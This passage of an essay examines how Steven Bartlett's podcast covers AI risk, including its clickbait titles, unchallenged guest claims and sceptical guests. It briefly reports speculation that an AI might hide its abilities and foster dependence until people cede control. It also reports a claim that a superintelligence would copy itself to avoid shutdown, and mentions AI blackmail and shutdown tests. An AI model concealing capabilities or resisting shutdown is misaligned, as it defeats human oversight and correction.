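Bartlett gave Harris more detail five months later. He said he usually hears such things "one step removed", from people he has known for years who have been in a room with a chief executive. One friend, a billionaire, thinks nobody should build the technology if there is even a 5% chance of disaster, and says some of the people running the companies put the chance much higher. Harris then described a co-founder who would accept a 20% risk of killing everyone for an 80% chance of utopia. Bartlett said he had heard a nearly identical story from another friend, and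 that the co-founder's blasé manner had shocked him.

The two matching accounts may not corroborate each other, because both men may have heard the same anecdote through the same circle of wealthy people in technology. Neither of them named the founder, so nobody can check the story with him.

The contrast with what leaders say in public is also less sharp than Bartlett suggests. Harris pointed out that Musk had given the same 20% figure on Joe Rogan's podcast. In May 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bartlett's complaint about emphasis is stronger, since company leaders talk about curing cancer far more often than about that statement.

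Bartlett would like to put the question to Altman, and said in November 2025 that he had been inviting him for two years. He guessed that Altman or his team didn't want to have this particular conversation, since Altman seemed to be on some other podcast every week. That may be right, and a chief executive might also avoid an interviewer who had already told millions of people that men in his position were hiding what they thought.

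In August 2026 Bartlett interviewed Ed Zitron, a British writer who considers the AI industry a bubble and generative AI a "con". According to The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Calls BS On AI* (2026), Zitron thinks a crash could bring down the whole economy. The full title adds that "they all know it". Zitron and Harris can therefore both appeal to a suspicion that AI leaders are hiding something, but Harris suggests that they secretly expect to build a god, while Zitron suggests that they secretly think their product is worthless.

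### An investor and user of AI

Bartlett told Harris that he was investing in the benefits of AI and lived in a "weird state of contradiction". He said that anyone who looked up his investments would notice the contradiction. He defended himself by saying that everything in life is a trade-off and that he wanted to be clear about both sides of this one.

A person can fear superintelligence and still pay for software that edits video without much contradiction, just as someone can oppose nuclear weapons and use electricity from a nuclear power station. Funding a company that is trying to build AGI would be much harder to reconcile with Bartlett's warnings than funding one that uses AI to make cartoons.

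His best-known AI projects are milder. In 2025 he launched *100 CEOs with Steven Bartlett*, an animated documentary series about business figures such as Richard Branson and Musk, hosted by a synthetic copy of his voice. Bartlett writes the first draft of each script and AI does the rest of the production, according to People of Color in Tech's *Steven Bartlett’s New Podcast Is Hosted By His AI Clone* (2025). FlightStory used tools from the AI companies Runway, ElevenLabs and Wondercraft, and is open about how it makes the episodes.

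He also co-founded Flightcast, a video podcast hosting and distribution platform with built-in AI, with Rox Codes, a former engineer for the YouTube star MrBeast. It launched publicly in 2025. *The Diary of a CEO* had quietly run on Flightcast during two years of trials, according to Tubefilter's *Steven Bartlett co-founds a new video podcast distribution platform* (2025), so the interviews that warn about AI reached their audience with the help of an AI product that Bartlett partly owns.

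The children's programme *Steven's World* met with more hostility. It would use AI to turn lessons from the podcast into a show for YouTube and Spotify, which Bartlett planned to release in the summer of 2026. Writing in *The Independent*, Rosseinsky (2026), in *Bartlett’s AI show for kids adds yet more fuel to the ire*, described an early concept in which a young Bartlett leads a group of talking vegetables who sing and give advice on mindset and motivation. She found the result uncanny. She also complained about recycled "podcast truisms", an objection that would apply equally to a show made without AI.

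Bartlett told Hinton that fraudsters were using the same kind of technology against him, running advertisements on X and Meta's platforms in which a fake version of his face and voice promoted a cryptocurrency scam. His team had spent weeks asking Meta to remove the advertisements, but each time one came down another appeared. Some victims who had lost several hundred pounds wrote to him angrily because they believed he had recommended the scheme. He later told Harris that much of his life depends on people recognising his voice, from his bank to his girlfriend, and Harris said that three seconds of speech is now enough to copy a voice.

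A cloned voice also reads the script in *100 CEOs*, but Bartlett agreed to it and the audience knows. He made a similar argument in 2025 when he warned YouTube about training AI on creators' videos. These complaints are about consent and honesty, and he could hold all of them without believing that AI will ever threaten human survival.

### Yampolskiy with three hosts

In June 2024, Yampolskiy gave a long interview to Lex Fridman, a computer scientist whose podcast is largely about science and technology. He gave two more, to Joe Rogan in July 2025 and to Bartlett that September. His central claim in all three was that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely.

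Fridman tested Yampolskiy's argument most closely. He asked for the probability that superintelligence would destroy human civilisation within the next hundred years. He suggested that dangerous abilities would appear gradually, which would let people learn from smaller accidents. He also read out arguments by Yann LeCun, who maintains that AI is something engineers design, not a natural phenomenon that happens to them, and that they can make it extremely reliable before it is widely used, as they did with jet engines. Yampolskiy replied that an engine doesn't adapt or make plans, so engineers can test it in a way that they can't test a superintelligence.

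Rogan explored the idea more than he resisted it. He began with the optimists' view that AI will be good for people overall. Yampolskiy answered that some of those same people have publicly put the chance of human extinction at 20 or 30%. Later Rogan said that if he were an AI, he would hide his abilities. Yampolskiy agreed that people would not know, and added that a system might slowly get them to depend on it until they gave up control voluntarily.

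Bartlett spent much more time on what the claim would mean for his listeners. He asked which jobs would survive, and how people should live and spend their time if the forecast was right. He did raise an objection that viewers leave under videos like his, that somebody could just pull the plug. Yampolskiy asked him to try switching off a computer virus or the Bitcoin network, which run on machines all over the world, and said that a superintelligence would have copied itself before anyone tried to turn it off. That answer is reasonable for a system that has already escaped, but weaker for one that still runs in a few large data centres, where its owners could cut the power if they noticed the danger in time.

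## The dispute over whether the show informs or alarms

Bengio told Bartlett he came on the show because public opinion could change the race to build AI. If he is right, the interviews matter a good deal, because few scientists get to speak for so long to so many people who hadn't sought them out. Hinton's interview ran an hour and a half, and Kokotajlo's ran two hours.

Hinton spent part of his interview on The Diary of a CEO teaching. He said that a brain seems to keep predicting the next word and to learn most when a word surprises it. A listener learns almost nothing from "fish and chips", but "fish and cucumber" makes her wonder why the speaker said cucumber. Engineers train language models in a broadly similar way. Hinton also pointed out that Europe's AI rules exempt military uses, so governments are willing to regulate companies but not themselves. A short news item about his extinction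 estimate would probably leave out both points.

The show notes for Kokotajlo's interview on The Diary Of A CEO link to his two scenarios and to a reading list from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A sceptical listener can therefore check the argument in writing.

Critics mainly complain that Bartlett's team promotes the interviews with titles chosen for clicks, and that Bartlett does not test his guests' extreme claims.

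### Titles and conversations

An episode's packaging is its title, thumbnail image, opening clips and description. Bartlett's team billed the 2023 interview with Gawdat as an emergency episode, though Gawdat did not accept that word in his second answer. The packaging differs more from the conversation in Hinton's case. The table's left column draws on the title and notes that The Diary Of A CEO published in June 2025, and the right column draws on the conversation.

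| Packaging | What Hinton told Bartlett |
|---|---|
| "We've Already Lost Control!" | "There's still a chance" of developing AI that won't want to take over |
| Speaking out "got him SILENCED" | Google encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety |
| He left Google to warn people | He left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire |
| "Deep REGRET" for helping create AI | He is sad about it but doesn't feel particularly guilty |
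| A "real 20% chance" of extinction | 10 to 20%, based on gut feeling |

The title is the most misleading of these. Hinton ended by pleading for enormous resources to be put into safety research, which would have little point if people had already lost control. He called himself agnostic about the outcome, saying that when he is slightly depressed he thinks "people are toast", and when he is cheerful he thinks they will find a way.

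The line about silencing has slightly more support. Hinton said that people who work for a big company censor themselves, and he timed his departure so that he could speak freely at a conference at MIT, but neither amounts to anyone silencing him.

Bartlett's team often presents well-known opinions as revelations. The team wrote in the notes to Hinton's episode that he "breaks his silence", although he had left Google and begun giving public warnings two years earlier. It described Gawdat as "finally" speaking out in 2023, although he had already published a book on the subject, *Scary Smart*, which Bartlett mentioned during the interview. It described Kokotajlo as "FINALLY" speaking in July 2026, when *AI 2027* had been out for more than a year.

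The team also called three guests whistleblowers in less than four months. Kokotajlo has a fair claim to the word, since he was prepared to lose a fortune to criticise his former employer. Gawdat, who got the label in The Diary of a CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), had left Google years earlier. Karen Hao, billed as an "AI Whistleblower" in March 2026, is an investigative journalist who has never been an insider at the companies she covers.

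The title of Kokotajlo's episode refers to a 70% chance of AI "going horribly wrong", but the episode notes describe it as a 70% chance of extinction, a narrower and more alarming outcome. A later line puts the odds of catastrophe "as high as" 70%, which sounds like an upper limit. The chapter on the odds of extinction lasts less than seven minutes, and most of the second hour is about possible futures and what people could do to get a good one.

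The Diary Of A CEO put "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!" in the title of its Harris interview, and three weeks later used the same words for Bengio's, The Diary Of A CEO's *Creator of AI* (2025). Harris had said that most people in the industry expect AGI in two to ten years, so his title used the low end of that range. The show went further in Bengio's title, claiming that some jobs "Won't Exist in 24 Months!" Neither Bengio's argument about a 1% risk nor the shutdown tests he cited provides a two-year date.

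The title of Gawdat's June 2026 episode put the deadline three years away. Taken literally, all these titles together moved the deadline from late 2027 to mid-2029. The guests have different expectations, but the word "we" makes each deadline sound like a settled fact.

### How a title gets more frightening

Split testing may explain some of this. A team shows different viewers different titles or images and keeps whichever gets the most clicks. Matt Lakajev, who runs the consultancy Seven Figure Creators, told Lee (2026) for *From credibility to clickbait* that people respond first to danger, then recognition, then novelty. He thinks a team that keeps testing forever will end up with "World War III or porn".

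Titles can become more alarming without anyone intending it. Suppose a calm title draws 50 clicks for every thousand people who see it, and a slightly more frightening one draws 60. The team keeps the second and tests it against an even more frightening one. After five rounds of 20% gains, the title draws about 124 clicks per thousand, but no test has measured whether it still fits the interview.

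Lee quotes only Lakajev in the article and includes no reply from the show. Lakajev is a consultant who, as far as the article indicates, has not worked on the show's tests, and he offers no results from them. His example is about geopolitics rather than AI. He says viewers clicked on an interview with the analyst Jiang Xueqin expecting to hear that a third world war had begun, but Jiang wasn't saying that.

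One AI episode, the interview with Zitron, offers some support for his suspicion. The Diary Of A CEO has released it under at least two titles, including "2027 Is When It All Breaks!" Split testing could explain this, but so could an editor changing the title after publication.

Hinton made a similar complaint on the show. He said that YouTube and Facebook show people whatever will make them click, which tends to be more and more extreme, and that YouTube therefore needs regulation. Bartlett agreed and added that the algorithms drive people away from nuance and common sense.

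The best defence of the titles is that they attract people who would never choose to spend 90 minutes on neural networks, and that the interview then corrects the exaggeration. This works for those who listen to the end, but most people who see a thumbnail scroll past it, and all they learn from Hinton's is that control of AI is already lost. Hinton thought the one useful thing ordinary people could do was press their governments to make companies work on safety, and people who believe control is already lost have little reason to do that.

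### When Bartlett lets a claim stand

The most systematic evidence on how the show handles doubtful claims comes from its health episodes. The BBC World Service reviewed 23 of them, released between April and November 2024, and found potentially harmful claims in 15. Those 15 contained an average of 14 such claims each, or about 210 in total (Ross, 2024, *Steven Bartlett podcast Diary of CEO sharing harmful health claims*). Some later accounts misreport these figures. BusinessCloud, for example, reported an average of 14 for each episode, but the average across all 23 would be about nine.

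Four specialists checked the claims for the BBC: a cancer researcher, a surgeon, a diabetes adviser to the NHS, and Heidi Larson, a professor who studies public confidence in healthcare. They found that some guests gave accurate information but most spread misleading claims. Larson worried that listeners would give up treatments that could save their lives.

Aseem Malhotra, a cardiologist and guest on the show, told Bartlett that the Covid vaccines had been a net negative for society. Full Fact's *Doctor makes misleading Covid vaccine claims on Diary of a CEO podcast* found it false that fewer people would have died without the vaccines, because there is clear evidence that they prevented far more deaths than they caused. Another guest, the cancer researcher Thomas Seyfried, compared modern cancer treatments to "medieval cures" and said a ketogenic diet could help. Both men stood by their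 claims.

Josiah Gogarty complained in UnHerd (2024) that Bartlett had challenged neither of them. Bartlett had told Malhotra that he wanted to present the other side of the argument, and that the truth is "usually somewhere in the middle". Gogarty answered that in science the truth is usually one thing or the other. He also thought that shows like Bartlett's value information mainly for how surprising it is.

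Flight Studio, the Bartlett company that produced the podcast at the time, called the BBC's account misleading. It said that the show offers guests freedom of expression and that the BBC had reviewed 15 of nearly 400 episodes, or less than 4%. The BBC had reviewed 23 episodes, all on health, and its finding applied to 15 of them. The relevant share for a finding about health episodes is therefore 65%. The company had a stronger objection to conclusions about the whole show, because the BBC had deliberately picked one subject.

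The BBC's review can't be used to judge how accurate the AI episodes are, because the BBC did not examine any of them, and because Hinton and Bengio have a standing in their field that Malhotra does not have in vaccine research. The review does suggest that Bartlett will often let a guest's error pass, since he has to judge technical claims on the spot from people who know more about the subject than he does.

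In a 2023 conversation with Gawdat on The Diary of a CEO, Bartlett suggested that ChatGPT was already smarter than 99.99% of people, and Gawdat agreed. Moments later, Gawdat called it "not a very intelligent machine" that simply predicts the next word. These statements are hard to reconcile, but Bartlett moved on to creativity without asking Gawdat to explain them. An explanation would have helped anyone trying to understand what language models can do.

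Hinton's interview contains subtler examples. He said more than once that companies are legally required to maximise profit, and Bartlett replied that in that case "we almost can't blame the company". But company law generally gives directors considerable freedom to weigh other interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Correcting Hinton's claim would not undermine his case for regulation, since competition can push companies towards profit without any legal duty, but it would make their leaders more responsible for their choices.

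Towards the end, Bartlett said that the unnamed head of a major company had told him its staff had fallen from just over 7,000 to 3,600 and would reach 3,000 by the end of the summer because of AI agents. Hinton took this as a sign that job losses were already happening. The evidence is doubtful, because about 2,000 of the jobs had gone by the previous year and neither man asked how many of those cuts were related to AI.

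Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting regulator, does not regulate podcasts, so its rules on accuracy and impartiality don't apply to the show. After the podcaster Chris Williamson criticised a woman on the show who had listed reasons not to have children, Bartlett's spokesperson said in 2025 that Bartlett does not adopt his guests' opinions. The spokesperson called holding a host responsible for all of them "a fundamental misunderstanding of the long-form interview format".

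That is reasonable for opinions about how to live. It is less convincing for factual claims that a producer could check before release, such as those about a vaccine's effects. It doesn't cover the packaging, because Bartlett's own team writes that. The notes for Gawdat's return in 2026, for example, list "how AI can give you a 400-point IQ boost" among the things he explains. The wording presents this as fact, though IQ scores don't go nearly that high.

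### Do the critics balance the warnings?

Bartlett's more sceptical guests in 2026 gave his audience different reasons to doubt what it had heard. Hao's interview came first, on 26 March. The Diary Of CEO's *AI Whistleblower* (2026) describes her as a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter who wrote *Empire of AI*, and says she drew on accounts from 90 OpenAI employees. She argued that talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China may be misleading and politically driven. Her argument bears on Harris's case because fear of China is one of the main reasons companies give for not slowing down.

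According to Summify's *AI Whistleblower*, a machine-generated summary of the interview, Hao also accused AI companies of exploiting workers and other people's intellectual property. She suggested that Altman had used talk of existential risk strategically, to persuade Musk to help found OpenAI. If she is right, listeners have a reason to be careful when a company warns about its own product, though Altman's motives would not show whether the risk is real.

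Scott Galloway, a podcaster and professor of marketing at New York University, followed on 4 May. He said the AI job apocalypse was marketing hype and argued that AI and robots would make the rich richer and reshape work, but not necessarily destroy it. The title of The Diary of a CEO's *Scott Galloway* (2026) includes the line "The Rich Don't Need You Anymore!" Someone who saw only the title might well expect to hear that the job apocalypse was coming.

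Zitron went furthest. According to the notes that The Diary Of A CEO published on 27 August, he argued that superintelligence is a myth sold by billionaires, that AI won't take people's jobs, and that data centres could leave a "$500 billion debt bomb". He also explained why, in his view, OpenAI and Anthropic "can't turn a profit". It is not yet clear whether the industry's spending will pay off.

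The chapter list for Zitron's episode suggests that Bartlett tested him fairly hard, with chapters on whether human error is any better than AI error, how technology executives would reply, AI systems that blackmail people, and what would change Zitron's mind. Galloway's episode has a chapter on what would prove the sceptics wrong. In Kokotajlo's episode, the chapter on whether AI experts are overreacting lasts about a minute and a half. Chapter titles are a rough guide to a conversation, but these fit with Bartlett's own view that the danger is serious.

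Sceptics were reasonably well represented on the show in 2026, but they had less expertise in AI than the earlier guests. Hinton, Russell and Bengio are leading AI scientists, while Hao is a journalist, Galloway teaches marketing and Zitron runs a public relations firm. Outsiders may see a company's finances or a chief executive's motives more clearly than a scientist does, but none of the three could speak as a researcher who has worked on advanced AI and expects people to stay in control of it. LeCun could, but listeners to Hinton's episode heard LeCun's view only from Hinton, who called it extreme.

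The sceptics don't answer the warnings point by point. Zitron mainly argues that superintelligence isn't coming, and Yampolskiy that nobody could control it if it did, so they could both be right. Gawdat and Zitron do contradict each other on jobs. Gawdat predicted in June that 30% of jobs would disappear by 2027, and Zitron said in August that AI wouldn't take them. The notes introduce both claims with the word "why", as though each were established. If the truth lay in the middle, as Bartlett suggests, about 15% of jobs would disappear, but neither man gave any evidence for that figure. A debate between them would have been more useful than two interviews, because each would have had to explain what the other had got wrong.

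Some people who are more worried about AI than Bartlett find the show too thin. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and thinks AI may well kill everyone, complained that the AI episode with the evolutionary biologist Bret Weinstein was shallow. His complaint is a reminder that an alarming episode can still leave out most of the argument for alarm.

### Whether the show changes minds

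Bengio's reason for coming on the show depends on its effect, and there is very little evidence of what that effect is. No published survey or experiment seems to have measured how the AI interviews affect listeners' opinions, and no parliamentary record appears to attribute a policy change to them. Newspapers and websites often report what the guests said, so the interviews reach people who don't subscribe, but someone can read a headline about Hinton without changing their mind.

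Bartlett told Hinton that politicians, entrepreneurs and "some royal people" come up to him to say they listen. If so, the show may matter more through a few powerful listeners than through its millions of ordinary ones. But he did not say any of them had acted on what they heard, and people who approach a host probably already admire his work.

Polls on AI can't settle the matter either. If public concern rises while the show grows, people may be reacting to chatbots they use, layoffs at work or other news. Listeners also choose what to play, so those who finish a two-hour interview about extinction may already have been worried.

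An experiment could avoid these problems fairly cheaply. Researchers could show one randomly chosen group only the title and thumbnail of Hinton's episode, play the whole interview to a second group, and give a third something unrelated. They could then ask everyone how likely they think a catastrophe is, what might cause it, and whether they would write to a politician about it. If the first group were more frightened than the second but less willing to write, the title and thumbnail would be undermining Hinton's message.
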